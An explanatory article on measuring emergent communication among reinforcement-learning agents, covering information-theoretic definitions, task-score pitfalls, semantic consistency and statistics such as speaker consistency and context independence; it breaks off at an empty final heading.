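# Do emergent messages carry information at all? Pitfalls in measuring agent communication

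## How agents learn to signal, and what counts as communication

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop during training, without a designer deciding in advance what any symbol means. Researchers give two or more agents a shared task and a message channel, and reward them for doing the task well. If messages help, the agents may settle on a code. Some researchers hope these codes will help explain how human language arose, while others want to build machines that can coordinate with one another and eventually with people. Both groups need to know whether the agents are communicating at all.

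The basic model that neural networks now run comes from *Convention* (1969), in which the philosopher David Lewis defended the idea that meaning can rest on convention. *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020) describes his model as a pairing of two behaviours, making signs and interpreting them. Lewis started from Paul Revere's lantern code, in which one lantern meant an attack by land and two meant an attack by sea. The code works because the person who hangs the lanterns and the people who watch for them follow matching rules, not because two lanterns resemble the sea.

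### The training setting

Emergent communication replaces Lewis's people with neural networks that have to learn the rules. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) gives a standard form of this setting. At each time step, an agent receives a partial observation of the world and the messages other agents sent at the previous step. Based on these inputs, it draws an action from its action policy and a message from its message policy. A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every option in every situation. The action changes the world and can earn reward, while the message only reaches the other agents.

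Both policies begin with random weights, so the first messages are noise. The agents then improve by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. A common method is the REINFORCE rule. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) explains that this rule makes a choice more likely after it has led to reward and less likely otherwise. The rule treats a message like any other choice. Nobody corrects the speaker's vocabulary, so a symbol acquires a use only through repeated play.

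The speaker usually sends a discrete message, which is one symbol or a short string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. Discreteness makes messages resemble words, but it also affects how the agents learn. If agents exchange continuous vectors, error signals can flow back through the channel from the listener into the speaker, and Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the two agents are then effectively a single large network. With discrete symbols and ordinary reinforcement learning, each agent treats the other as part of its environment and learns only from reward.

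Agents are also not penalized for sending messages. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". The speaker can lie, and sending a message does not commit it to any action. A message can therefore affect anyone's reward only through what the listener does next.

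In *Lecture 4* of an MIT game theory course, Wolitzky (2024) notes that every cheap-talk game has a "babbling equilibrium", in which messages are uninformative. *Signaling Games* (2007) defines this as an equilibrium in which the sender's strategy does not depend on its private information and the receiver's strategy does not depend on the signal. Neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, because the receiver can learn nothing from the messages and the sender cannot influence a receiver that ignores them. Informative equilibria can also exist, provided that the two sides' interests align to some extent. Agents that share a reward therefore have a reason to communicate, but babbling is still an equilibrium for them.

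### Referential games and situated environments

Tasks vary widely in how much they depend on the communication channel. The referential game is at the high end, because the speaker knows the target and the listener must identify it from the message. In a well-known version that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the speaker sees two photographs, say a dog and a car, and learns that the car is the target. It sends one symbol. The listener sees the same photographs in random order, without knowing the target, and points to one of them. Both agents earn a reward if it points to the car. A listener that ignores the symbol will be right half the time, and it can do better only by using the symbol. Games of this kind dominate the field. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of emergent languages, counts 43 papers that use the design with minor variations, after what it calls a brief and non-exhaustive search.

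Agents in a situated environment can act as well as send messages, so they can earn reward without communicating. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) uses nearly the smallest possible example, a table of payoffs with a message channel added. In Battle of the Sexes, two players each choose between the opera and a fight. If they choose differently, both get 0. If both choose the opera, the first player gets 2 and the second gets 1. If both choose the fight, the first gets 1 and the second gets 2.

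When Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on this table, the agents learned to coordinate without visibly using the channel, although a message such as "opera tonight" would seem to be just what they needed. The average reward was 1.5, which is what a player earns if the pair always meets and each venue is equally common across pairs. The messages carried no measurable information about the agents' actions. Because the payoffs never changed, each agent could adapt to what the other had been doing.

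Situated tasks differ in how much communication can help. In *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (2026), two simulated humanoids were rigidly coupled to each other, and even an oracle channel, which supplies the right information without any learning, changed the result by no more than 0.001 compared with silence. Communication made a difference when two agents shared an object but could not both observe the target. Researchers who use the first kind of task will learn very little about communication, however good the agents are.

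### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Any claim that messages "carry information" needs a unit of information, which is the nat if we use natural logarithms. Information theory defines three related quantities, and a fair coin can illustrate each.

Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is before anybody looks at it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)

Each face of a fair coin has probability ½, so the coin's entropy is H = −(½ ln ½ + ½ ln ½) = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. A coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

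Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; M) = H(X) − H(X | M) = Σ p(x, m) ln [ p(x, m) / (p(x) p(m)) ]

Here H(X | M) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once M is known. Suppose a speaker sees the coin and sends A for heads and B for tails. The message then removes all the uncertainty, so I = ln 2 − 0 = ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the speaker picks its symbol at random or always sends A, the message doesn't reduce the uncertainty, and I = 0. Mutual information is high only when a speaker's messages vary overall but are predictable in any given situation. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't show which variable influences the other.

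Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution, P, departs from another, Q:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(x) ln [ p(x) / q(x) ]

Let Q be a listener's betting policy when it hears nothing, with heads and tails at ½ each, and let P be its policy after it hears A, with heads at 1. Then the divergence of P from Q is D = 1 · ln(1 / ½) = ln 2. If the message leaves the policy unchanged, D = 0. The order matters, because the divergence of Q from P is infinite here, since tails has probability ½ under Q and 0 under P.

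Mutual information is the average divergence between what one believes about X after a message and what one believed before it. In the coin example, each message produces a divergence of ln 2, so the mutual information is also ln 2.

### Positive signalling and positive listening

Lowe and colleagues propose two prerequisites for communication. The first, positive signalling, is that one agent produces a signal that correlates in some way with its observation or intended action. The second, positive listening, is that another agent updates its belief or changes its behaviour after observing the signal.

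Formally, an agent shows positive signalling if the whole sequence of messages it sends over an episode is statistically dependent on its sequence of observations or its sequence of actions. This means that the messages have mutual information above zero with at least one of the two sequences. Any form of dependence counts, so an agent may signal about what it sees, what it is about to do or what it did earlier.

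The formal version of positive listening concerns the listener's policy π. An agent listens if there is some message m from another agent for which

‖π(o, **0**) − π(o, m)‖ > 0

where o is the listener's observation and **0** is a string of zeros in place of the message. The bars stand for a distance between the courses of behaviour that the policy would be expected to produce in the two cases. Lowe and colleagues do not commit themselves to a particular distance. Kullback-Leibler divergence between action probabilities is one natural way to put a number on the change, and Eccles and colleagues use it to estimate a listener's response.

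*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from a pursuit game on a ten-by-ten grid. At step 9, one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message. At step 10, a second agent, which is blind by design, reverses direction and heads for the prey. The second agent is probably listening, but the definition depends on what it would have done in the same position without the message, and a single recorded episode cannot show that.

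Lowe and colleagues describe their own definitions as "very loose", and say that most agents able to communicate will satisfy them to some degree. A speaker whose symbol matches the coin 51 times in 100 is signalling, because its messages depend on what it sees, but the mutual information is only about 0.0002 nats. A speaker that gets the coin right 90 times in 100 reaches about 0.37 nats, and a perfect one reaches 0.69. Under a yes-or-no definition, all three count as signalling. Similarly, an agent counts as listening even if its probabilities shift only slightly when one rare symbol arrives, which is to be expected of almost any neural network with a message among its inputs. It is therefore more useful to ask how much an agent signals or listens. The definitions serve mainly to sort the available measurements by which of the two behaviours they capture.

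The definition of listening is also loose because it compares a message with zeros. An agent that reacts the same way to every real message would pass, although it could not learn anything from which message it received. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, address this in language models that pass internal numerical representations to one another instead of text. They keep both of the older conditions. The sender signals if its message reveals whether its own answer is correct, and the receiver listens if its predictions differ with and without the message. They then add a comparison in which the receiver gets a message that the sender produced for a different test question. Only this comparison tests whether the receiver responds to the particular message it was sent.

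Not every definition requires a change in behaviour. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of 181 papers, counts an agent as listening if it actively processes a message, even if it then disregards it. This is a reasonable account of listening, and people do this too, but it is much less helpful for measurement because an agent that considers a message and rejects it acts just like one that never read it. An experimenter observing from outside can check only the behavioural definition.

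### Four combinations

Signalling is something the speaker does and listening is something the listener does, so a pair of agents can show either one without the other. Suppose a speaker sees the result of a fair coin flip, a listener bets on that result, and both earn a reward when the bet is right.

| Combination | Speaker | Listener | Information about the coin in the message | Information about the message in the bet | Bets won |
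|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling and listening | Sends A for heads, B for tails | Bets heads on A, tails on B | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats | 100% |
| Signalling without listening | Sends A for heads, B for tails | Always bets heads | 0.69 nats | 0 | 50% |
| Listening without signalling | Sends A or B at random | Bets heads on A, tails on B | 0 | 0.69 nats | 50% |
| Neither | Sends A or B at random | Always bets heads | 0 | 0 | 50% |

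Only the pair that does both gains anything. An observer who recorded the coin and the messages but not the bets could not tell the first row from the second.

Listening can be useful even without signalling. In the opera-and-fight game, suppose a bystander with no stake in the outcome sends the same random symbol to both players. If both go to the opera on A and to the fight on B, they always meet, and over time they share the better payoff equally. This is called a correlated equilibrium. The symbol carries no information about the world, but both players benefit from acting on it. If one of the players sent the symbol and then acted on it, the message would correlate with the sender's action and would count as signalling under the formal definition.

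### Why signalling seems to need a listener

The second row of the table is the puzzling one. Suppose the listener behaves the same way whatever it hears. Messages affect the reward only through the listener's behaviour, so the speaker's average reward is the same whichever symbol it sends. REINFORCE then does not systematically favour any symbol. Researchers often also add an entropy bonus, a small reward for unpredictable behaviour that keeps agents exploring, and this pushes the message policy towards randomness.

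A speaker also cannot easily start the process alone. Eccles and colleagues observe that if a task has a single, deterministic best policy without communication, the listener should ignore messages that are close to random. A speaker whose messages carried only a little information would therefore get no response, so training would not push it to signal more clearly.

On this reasoning, messages that track what a speaker sees or does are indirect evidence that another agent is listening. Otherwise, Lowe and colleagues ask, "why would the agent signal in the first place?" The argument is attractive because recorded messages are much easier to obtain than proof of their effects.

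But it assumes that only reward, which the speaker earns through the listener's actions, shapes the messages. *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) deliberately breaks that assumption. Its speakers must transmit their learned representation of what they observe, and a separate training objective keeps that representation informative, so they signal whether or not anybody responds. Experiments are needed to settle whether agents trained on task reward alone can also end up signalling when nobody responds, because reasoning about incentives cannot.

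## What a good task score shows about the messages

Most claims of emergent communication rest on a task score. Lowe and colleagues reviewed papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to emergent communication and found that all of them used this kind of evidence. Papers on referential games reported how often the agents succeeded, while those on games with other actions showed that agents earned more reward when they had a communication channel. Both are sensible measures, but what they prove depends on whether the agents could have scored well without the messages.

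### Splitting the score in a referential game

In *Emergent Communication*, Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022) worked out what makes up the score in a referential game. In their main version of the game, a speaker sees an object x and sends a message m, and the listener assigns a probability to every possible object. Let p(x) be how often each object appears, and q(x | m) the probability the listener assigns to the true object after receiving m. Training raises the average of ln q(x | m), the listener's expected log-likelihood. This average is 0 if the listener always assigns probability 1 to the true object, and negative otherwise.

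Every speaker has a best possible listener. If π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker sends m when it sees x, Bayes' rule gives the correct posterior:

p(x | m) = p(x) π(m | x) / Σ p(x′) π(m | x′)

A listener that had learned the speaker's habits perfectly would give exactly these probabilities. To see what an imperfect listener loses, add and subtract ln p(x | m):

ln q(x | m) = ln p(x | m) + ln [ q(x | m) / p(x | m) ]

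Over many games, the first part averages to minus the conditional entropy H(X | M), and the second to minus a Kullback-Leibler divergence:

E[ln q(x | m)] = −H(X | M) − E[ D( p(· | m) ‖ q(· | m) ) ]

The information term, H(X | M), is the uncertainty about the target that remains once the message is known. The divergence is the co-adaptation term, and it measures how far the listener's reading is from the correct posterior. Neither term can be negative, so each can only lower the score. The listener can reduce only the co-adaptation term. The speaker can reduce both, because it can make its messages less ambiguous and move towards a code that the listener already reads well.

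The coin game from the previous section shows how the terms combine. Their total is the loss, which is the negative expected log-likelihood, so lower is better.

| Speaker | Listener | Information term | Co-adaptation term | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always signals the coin correctly | Reads the code correctly, with 90% confidence | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Signals correctly 90 times in 100 | Uses the correct posterior | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
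| Sends symbols at random | Gives each side ½ | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Sends symbols at random | Trusts the symbol with 90% confidence | 0.69 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| Always signals the coin correctly | Reads the code backwards, with 90% confidence | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

A listener that hears nothing can do no better than give each object its ordinary frequency, which earns an expected log-likelihood of −H(X). For the coin, that is a loss of 0.69. Since H(X | M) = H(X) − I(X; M), the score of a listener that does hear messages is:

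E[ln q(x | m)] = −H(X) + I(X; M) − co-adaptation term

The agents can beat chance only if the mutual information exceeds the co-adaptation term. That term is never negative, so if they beat chance, the mutual information is positive and the messages carry information about the target.

The same conclusion holds if the agents are rewarded for correct guesses instead. If the messages were independent of the target, the listener's guesses based on them would be too, and its best strategy would be to always name the most common object. Rita and colleagues extend their split to accuracy rewards and to games where the listener chooses among candidates. The terms are then no longer simply an entropy and a divergence, but the information term still reaches zero only when each message identifies a single object.

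A task score proves that the messages carry information only if it beats chance, meaning the best score a listener could reach using everything except the message. If an experimenter always placed the target on the left, a listener could win every game without reading the message. The usual design shuffles the candidates to prevent this.

A poor score is harder to interpret. In the last row of the table, the messages identify the coin perfectly, but the pair does much worse than chance. Rita and colleagues found a milder version of this in trained networks. Their agents trained on 4,000 of a million possible objects, each with six attributes that could take ten values, until they reconstructed more than 99% correctly. To separate the two terms, the researchers froze the speaker and trained a new listener from scratch on its messages. They used the new listener's remaining loss to estimate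 the information term and the original listener's extra loss to estimate the co-adaptation term.

The information term fell close to zero even for objects outside the training set, so the speaker's messages identified those too. But the original listener had learned to read the code only for familiar objects, and its co-adaptation loss on new ones averaged 4.64. When the researchers restarted the listener after each update to the speaker and stopped its training before it overfitted, that loss averaged 1.10. The speaker's code also became easier to learn. A fresh listener trained on the same 4,000 objects recovered 95% of the attributes of new objects, compared with 58% under ordinary training. The ordinary agents therefore scored low on new objects because the listener failed to read the information in the messages.

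### Scoring well without messages

In a situated environment, an accurate chance score is much harder to find, because agents can also earn reward by using what they see and what they learn about each other's habits. Lowe and colleagues used payoff tables small enough to show how this happens.

Sometimes one action is best whatever the partner does. In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Defecting scores higher against either choice, so even a truthful message about the partner's plans would not change the best reply. Trained agents averaged 1.001 points, almost exactly the score for mutual defection, and their messages carried no measurable information about their actions.

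Agents can also score well by following a fixed convention, as they did in the opera-and-fight game. Lowe and colleagues saw the same thing with payoff tables that they filled with random numbers and kept fixed throughout training. With eight actions per player, agents earned 3.997 on average across 20 such tables, although each agent's messages carried only about 0.015 nats of information about its own next action.

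Lowe and colleagues tested agents in a setting where communication ought to help. They drew new payoffs every round, so no habit could work for long, and both agents could see both players' payoffs. The payoffs averaged zero, so agents acting at random would have earned about 0. The trained agents earned 1.43 with two actions each, 1.63 with four and 1.12 with eight. Compared with random play, they appear to coordinate rather well.

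The messages did not measurably raise the agents' rewards. Other pairs, trained with random symbols in place of their partner's messages, earned 1.42, 1.60 and 1.13, the same within the margin of error as pairs trained with real messages. To find out why, Lowe and colleagues trained separate networks to predict an agent's action from the information its partner had. Leaving out the message did not significantly reduce their accuracy. An agent that can see its partner's payoffs can already guess fairly well what the partner will do, so a message announcing the action adds little.

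### Comparing agents with and without a channel

The obvious remedy is to train a second set of agents from scratch without a channel and see how much lower they score. Agents that have already trained with a channel are unsuitable for this comparison because removing it gives them inputs they have never seen, and they may fail for that reason alone.

Lowe and colleagues regard a gain in this comparison as sufficient evidence of both signalling and listening. Messages can affect the reward only through listeners' responses, so agents whose messages got no response should earn the same as agents without a channel. If listeners responded to messages unrelated to anything the speaker saw or did, their responses would be noise, which should not raise the reward either. A random symbol could raise the reward if the speaker also acted on it, but it would then be related to the speaker's actions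 and so count as signalling.

This assumes that the channel changes nothing else. But it also adds inputs and outputs to each network and gives the agents more to learn, any of which could affect how well they learn to act. Results also vary by chance between runs. In the opera-and-fight game, a researcher who trained one pair with a channel and one without could easily see the first player's reward double because one pair had settled on the opera and the other on the fight. Researchers need many runs to distinguish a real gain from chance.

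However, agents can communicate without scoring higher than agents that don't. Lowe and colleagues point out that agents may reach a similar reward through a learned convention instead of messages. In the opera-and-fight game, a pair that agreed on a venue by message every night would earn an average of 1.5 per player, the same as a pair that always went to the opera out of habit. The comparison would show a gain of zero even though the first pair was communicating.

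Rewards are an even poorer guide to which of two algorithms produces better communication. Suppose that agents trained with algorithm A earn 9 with a channel and 8 without, while agents trained with algorithm B earn 7 with a channel and 3 without. A's agents score higher, probably because they are better at acting, but B's agents gain far more from the channel. Comparing the gains, as Lowe and colleagues suggest, is better than comparing the scores. But if 10 is the most that anyone can earn, A's agents also had less left to gain, so their smaller gain does not show that their messages were less informative or that their listeners paid less attention. Lowe and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the gain together with a direct measure of how messages change the listener's behaviour.

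### Information without concepts

If agents win a referential game almost every time, information must be passing between them. But their score doesn't show that the symbols mean something like "dog" or "car", even if the photographs are of dogs and cars.

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) tested this assumption on the two-photograph game from the previous section. Their photographs covered 463 concepts, such as beavers and bayonets, and the agents had 100 symbols. A vision network already trained to classify objects turned each photograph into a list of numbers, from which the agents formed their own internal representation. The two photographs always showed different concepts, so the simplest strategy would have been to keep the similarities that the vision network supplied and name the concepts.

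To see whether the agents did this, the researchers computed the similarity of every pair of images within one set of representations, did the same for another set, and correlated the two lists. Identical patterns of similarity give a score of 1. The researchers trained 100 pairs of agents, and 96 learned to communicate. In those 96, the score between the speaker's and the listener's representations was 0.98, but the score between each agent's representations and the input was only 0.33. In the four pairs that failed, the speaker and the listener scored only 0.39 with each other, while the speaker scored 0.58 with the input and the listener 0.42. The successful agents' representations had moved closer to each other and further from the input.

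On average, pictures of the same concept became less alike in the agents' representations than they were in the input. If the agents had merely stopped distinguishing one dog from another because the game didn't require it, such pictures should have become more alike. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the speaker's representation, while the similarity between pictures of a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

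Bouchacourt and Baroni then gave the agents pairs of random noise vectors. Agents from the original game still found the target 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. They also showed the agents each of 1,000 noise pairs twice, with a different member as the target each time. For more than 99% of the pairs, the speaker's preferred symbol changed with the target. This suggests that the symbols expressed a comparison between the two inputs, perhaps "the one with more of this property", rather than naming anything fixed.

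Success on noise shows that the agents' method does not require concepts, but it does not quite prove that they used none when they had real photographs. A second version of the game, in which the speaker and the listener saw different photographs of the same two concepts (two different beavers, for example), gives some reason for caution. The agents could not rely on details of a particular image, and only 19 of 100 pairs learned the game. The best of them scored 83% on new photographs and 87% on noise. The agents still aligned far better with each other (0.90) than with the input (0.40 and 0.37), and Bouchacourt and Baroni conclude that the representations do not capture conceptual properties here either. That seems slightly too strong. An agent could hardly match one beaver to another with 83% accuracy without using some feature that beavers tend to share, though that feature need not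 be anything a person would recognize as a meaning.

### Semantic consistency

The noise result might look like a quirk of one set of networks. Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024), in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, showed that the scoring rule itself permits codes of this sort. They began with a modest requirement for meaning, that inputs which receive the same message should resemble each other more than inputs chosen at random. They call this semantic consistency. For a speaker S, it requires:

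E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² | S(x₁) = S(x₂) ] < E[ ‖x₁ − x₂‖² ]

Equivalently, the variance among inputs that produce the same message must, on average, be smaller than the variance among all inputs.

They then compared two common tasks. In discrimination, the listener picks the target from a set of candidates. In reconstruction, the listener produces the target, and its loss is the squared distance between its answer and the target.

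A small case from their proofs shows the difference. The inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 6 and from −1 to −6, all equally likely, and the speaker has six messages. Suppose it sends one message for 1 and −1, another for 2 and −2, and so on. In a discrimination game with one distractor, the listener has to guess only when the distractor shares the target's message, which happens one time in six. It therefore succeeds in 11 games out of 12, about 92%.

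Now suppose the speaker groups neighbours instead, with one message for 1 and 2, another for 3 and 4, and so on. The listener again succeeds in 11 games out of 12, and the mutual information between input and message is still ln 6, or about 1.79 nats. But the variance within a message is only 0.25, compared with about 15.2 for the code that groups opposites. That code is not semantically consistent at all, because the variance of all the inputs together is also about 15.2.

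Discrimination cannot separate these codes because its best achievable loss depends only on how often the speaker uses each message. Any code that uses all the messages equally often is optimal, regardless of which inputs share a message. Reconstruction does separate them because the listener's best answer is the average of the inputs that share the message. When opposite inputs share a message, that average is always 0, so the loss is as high as if the listener had heard nothing. Ben Zion and colleagues prove that every optimal code for reconstruction is semantically consistent if the listener can compute any function and at least one consistent code is available to the speaker.

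Rita and colleagues also call their game "reconstruction", but it rewards the probability of the exact object and gives no credit for a near miss. Ben Zion and colleagues treat it as a form of discrimination. Its optimal codes maximize mutual information, regardless of which inputs are similar. So even the highest possible mutual information between targets and messages does not guarantee that inputs sharing a message are similar.

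Trained agents produced more consistent messages than the theory requires. Ben Zion and colleagues trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes and compared each code with a shuffled version, which randomly reassigned the pictures but kept the number per message. Variance among pictures that shared a message was 48% lower than in the shuffled version for agents trained on reconstruction, and 18% lower for agents trained on discrimination. The discrimination codes were therefore somewhat consistent, although nothing in their objective required it. Ranking the agents by task score would reverse the order, since the discrimination agents picked the target out of 41 candidates 62% of the time, against 32% for the reconstruction agents. On handwritten digits, the reconstruction agents did better on both measures.

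The definition measures resemblance by the distance between inputs. Its authors acknowledge that this is a weakness, because two pictures can have similar pixels without showing the same kind of thing. The definition works best as a minimum standard. If a code fails it on a sensible measure of distance, there is little reason to call the code meaningful, though a code that passes may still be very unlike words.

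### Successful misunderstandings

Even if symbols did stand for recognizable things, two agents might not use them in the same way. Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Successful Misunderstandings*, using a game between two agents in separate rooms. The speaker sees a red or green state and sends a signal, and the listener opens or closes a switch. Each state has one right action, and both agents receive the same reward. Neither sees what the other sees or does, and neither is told which action goes with which state. They take turns as speaker and listener.

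After 10,000 games, pairs of agents earned the full reward of 1.00. The researchers also checked whether the speaker would have taken the same action as the listener if it had received its own signal. On average, the two actions matched only 49% of the time. Most of the 1,000 runs were far from this average, with the agents agreeing almost always in about 40% of runs and almost never in another 40%.

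The table shows an example pair that never agrees, in a game where the right actions are to open on red and close on green.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Signal sent for red | A | B |
| Signal sent for green | B | A |
| Action on hearing A | Closes | Opens |
| Action on hearing B | Opens | Closes |

The agents succeed in every game. When agent 1 sees red, it sends A and agent 2 correctly opens the switch, but agent 1 would have closed the switch if it had received A. The pair uses a different code in each direction, and the game doesn't require the two codes to match. Messages in each direction carry the full 0.69 nats.

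When a third agent joins a pair that reads the messages in opposite ways, only one of the two can respond correctly to it. If it sends A for red, agent 2 acts correctly and agent 1 does not, and if it sends B, the reverse happens. After 10,000 more games, the average reward had recovered only to 0.80. The runs in which the original pair agreed returned to full success, while the runs with opposite readings scattered around chance.

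Groups of three that all played with one another from the beginning avoided the problem. They reached a reward of 0.99, and the speaker's reading matched the listener's action 98% of the time. They also coped well when a fourth agent arrived. Each listener in these groups hears two speakers and responds to a signal in the same way regardless of who sent it, so both speakers must use the signals alike to succeed. This applies to every pair of speakers, so all three end up with one code.

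A larger group is not enough by itself. When two of three agents could not play with each other at first, readings matched only 50% of the time. The reward was 0.71 after the researchers lifted the restriction. Four agents in two separate groups did no better, with a reward of 0.68.

The learning rule may partly explain the failure with newcomers. The agents' random exploration fell to zero over the first 5,000 games, so the original two had largely stopped trying anything new by the time the third agent arrived. More flexible agents might have repaired their code, but nobody could have told from their perfect score that it needed repair. The problem also arises only when agents both speak and listen. If one agent always speaks and the other always listens, the speaker never has to act on its own signals, so the pair needs only one code.

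## Statistics computed from recorded messages and actions

A task score is a poor measure of what the messages contributed, so researchers also examine the messages themselves. The easiest way is to log what the speaker saw, what it sent and what each agent did next in finished games, which doesn't require retraining the agents or interfering with a game. Several statistics can each summarize such a log as a single number.

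| Statistic | What it relates | What researchers use it to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker consistency (SC) | A message and the speaker's own next action | Signalling |
| Context independence | Single symbols and single concepts in the task | Signalling |
| Message entropy | Messages only | Signalling |
| Instantaneous coordination (IC) | A message and the other agent's next action | Listening |
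| Prediction classifier | A message, with or without other inputs, and either agent's action | Signalling or listening, depending on whose action |

Most of these statistics concern the speaker. Lowe and colleagues reviewed the measures in use and found only one, IC, designed explicitly to detect listening. The common practice of showing which messages accompany which observations also can reveal only signalling.

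### Speaker consistency

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's message and its own next action:

SC = Σ p(a, m) ln [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

The sum runs over all actions a and messages m. Researchers estimate p(a, m) by counting how often the agent sent m and then did a, and dividing by the number of games.

Suppose an agent sends A or B equally often and then turns left or right. After A it turns left 80% of the time, and after B it turns right 80% of the time.

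| | Turns left | Turns right |
|---|---|---|
| Sends A | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Sends B | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the messages were unrelated to the actions, every cell would be 0.25. Comparing the real cells with that value gives:

SC = 2 × 0.4 ln(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.25) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19 nats

The maximum here is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and a message that predicts the action four times out of five reaches only 28% of it.

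The maximum SC also grows with the number of actions, which makes raw values hard to compare. In the games with new random payoffs every round, Lowe and colleagues measured an SC of 0.187 with two actions, 0.476 with four and 0.541 with eight. The maximums for these games are ln 2, ln 4 and ln 8, so the measured values are 27%, 34% and 26% of the maximum, even though the last raw value is almost three times the first.

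A positive SC establishes signalling under the formal definition, once sampling error is ruled out, but an agent can also signal with an SC of zero. For example, a lookout that never moves and accurately reports every approaching enemy has an SC of zero, because it has only one action to predict. SC also misses messages about the speaker's earlier actions, and the usual version misses messages about actions after its next one. It doesn't measure anything about the listener, and Lowe and colleagues found that it stayed as high when they scrambled the messages during training.

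SC and IC both come from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, who used them to analyse agents trained with an influence reward. Their version of SC is a normalised score. For one agent, it can be written as:

½ [ average over m of (1 − H(a | m) / ln A) + average over a of (1 − H(m | a) / ln M) ]

H(a | m) is the entropy of the agent's actions in the games where it sent message m, and H(m | a) is the entropy of its messages in the games where it took action a. A and M are the numbers of actions and messages. This formula uses averages where the published one uses sums, because Jaques and colleagues describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, and with sums a perfect two-symbol code would score 2.

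For the agent in the example, both halves equal 0.28, as does SC divided by its maximum. In other cases the two versions differ, sometimes by a lot. The table counts only the symbols and actions that the agent uses.

| Speaker | SC in nats | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Message predicts a left or right turn 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Has two symbols for left and two others for right, and uses all four equally | 0.69 | 0.75 |
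| Always turns left and sends A or B at random | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always turns left and always sends A | 0 | 1 |

Jaques and colleagues wanted to measure how close the agent comes to a one-to-one match between symbols and actions, so synonyms reasonably lower the score. The last two rows are more worrying, because an agent that never varies its behaviour is perfectly consistent, but its messages cannot reduce anyone's uncertainty about it. The score is also somewhat inflated for an agent that does the same thing most of the time. A normalised score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how varied the agent's actions and messages were.

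*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines "speaker consistency" differently, as the cosine similarity between messages that accompany the same type of event. The messages are lists of numbers, and cosine similarity is 1 if two lists point in the same direction. The researchers took ten messages from episodes in which an agent first saw the prey and ten from episodes in which no agent saw it. The prey messages were significantly more alike than the others.

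This is evidence that the messages reflect what the speaker saw, because the researchers had a comparison group. The similarity score alone would not be evidence of this, since a speaker that sent the same list in every situation would score a perfect 1. The measure also does not involve the speaker's next action, so two papers can both report high speaker consistency without having measured the same property.

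### Context independence

SC treats a message as a single unit. When speakers send strings of symbols, researchers may also want to know whether each symbol has a stable meaning. Bogin, Geva and Berant (2018) proposed context independence to measure this in *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers*. In their grid world, the speaker sees a goal such as "collect two yellow blocks" and sends up to 20 symbols to the listener, who must then carry out the task. The concepts that symbols could stand for are colours, numbers and mission types.

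Bogin and colleagues used IBM model 1, a method from machine translation, to work out which symbols go with which concepts. Given many pairs of sentences in two languages, the method estimates which words correspond, ignoring word order. They treated the speaker's messages as one language and the lists of task concepts as the other, and ran the method on 1,000 episodes in both directions. This gave them p(v | c), the probability of symbol v given concept c, and p(c | v), the reverse.

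For each concept, they then chose the symbol v* that points to it most strongly, which is the one with the highest p(c | v). The score is:

CI = average over c of p(v* | c) × p(c | v*)

It reaches 1 only if every concept has one symbol and that symbol has no other use. If a speaker alternates evenly between two synonyms for every concept, p(v* | c) and the score both fall to ½, although listeners lose no information.

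One of the languages that emerged in their experiments scored 0.74. It used 7 for yellow, 2 for red and 4 for maroon, and usually 6, 0 and 3 for one, two and three, so "7 0" meant two yellow blocks. Blue was irregular, with "8 6" for one block, "8" for two and "9" for three. Every task still had its own message, so the irregularities lowered the score without making the language ambiguous.

In a more extreme case, the researchers built an artificial speaker that gave each task its own fixed random string. Listeners trained with this speaker solved almost every task when there was only one type of mission. But its context independence was between 0.09 and 0.17, not very far above the 0.01 to 0.03 of a speaker that sent random symbols. A low score therefore means that individual symbols lack stable meanings, but the messages as a whole may still be completely informative.

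The chance level also depends on the size of the game. Lowe and colleagues applied the measure to their payoff tables, where agents had 4 symbols for 2 actions, 6 for 4, or 10 for 8. If the actions serve as the concepts, random messages should score about 1 divided by the number of symbols times the number of actions, which is 0.125, 0.042 and 0.013. They scored 0.137, 0.057 and 0.021, slightly higher because choosing the best symbol for each concept also picks up chance patterns. Bogin and colleagues therefore recommend comparing scores only between settings with the same number of symbols and the same number of concepts.

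### Message entropy

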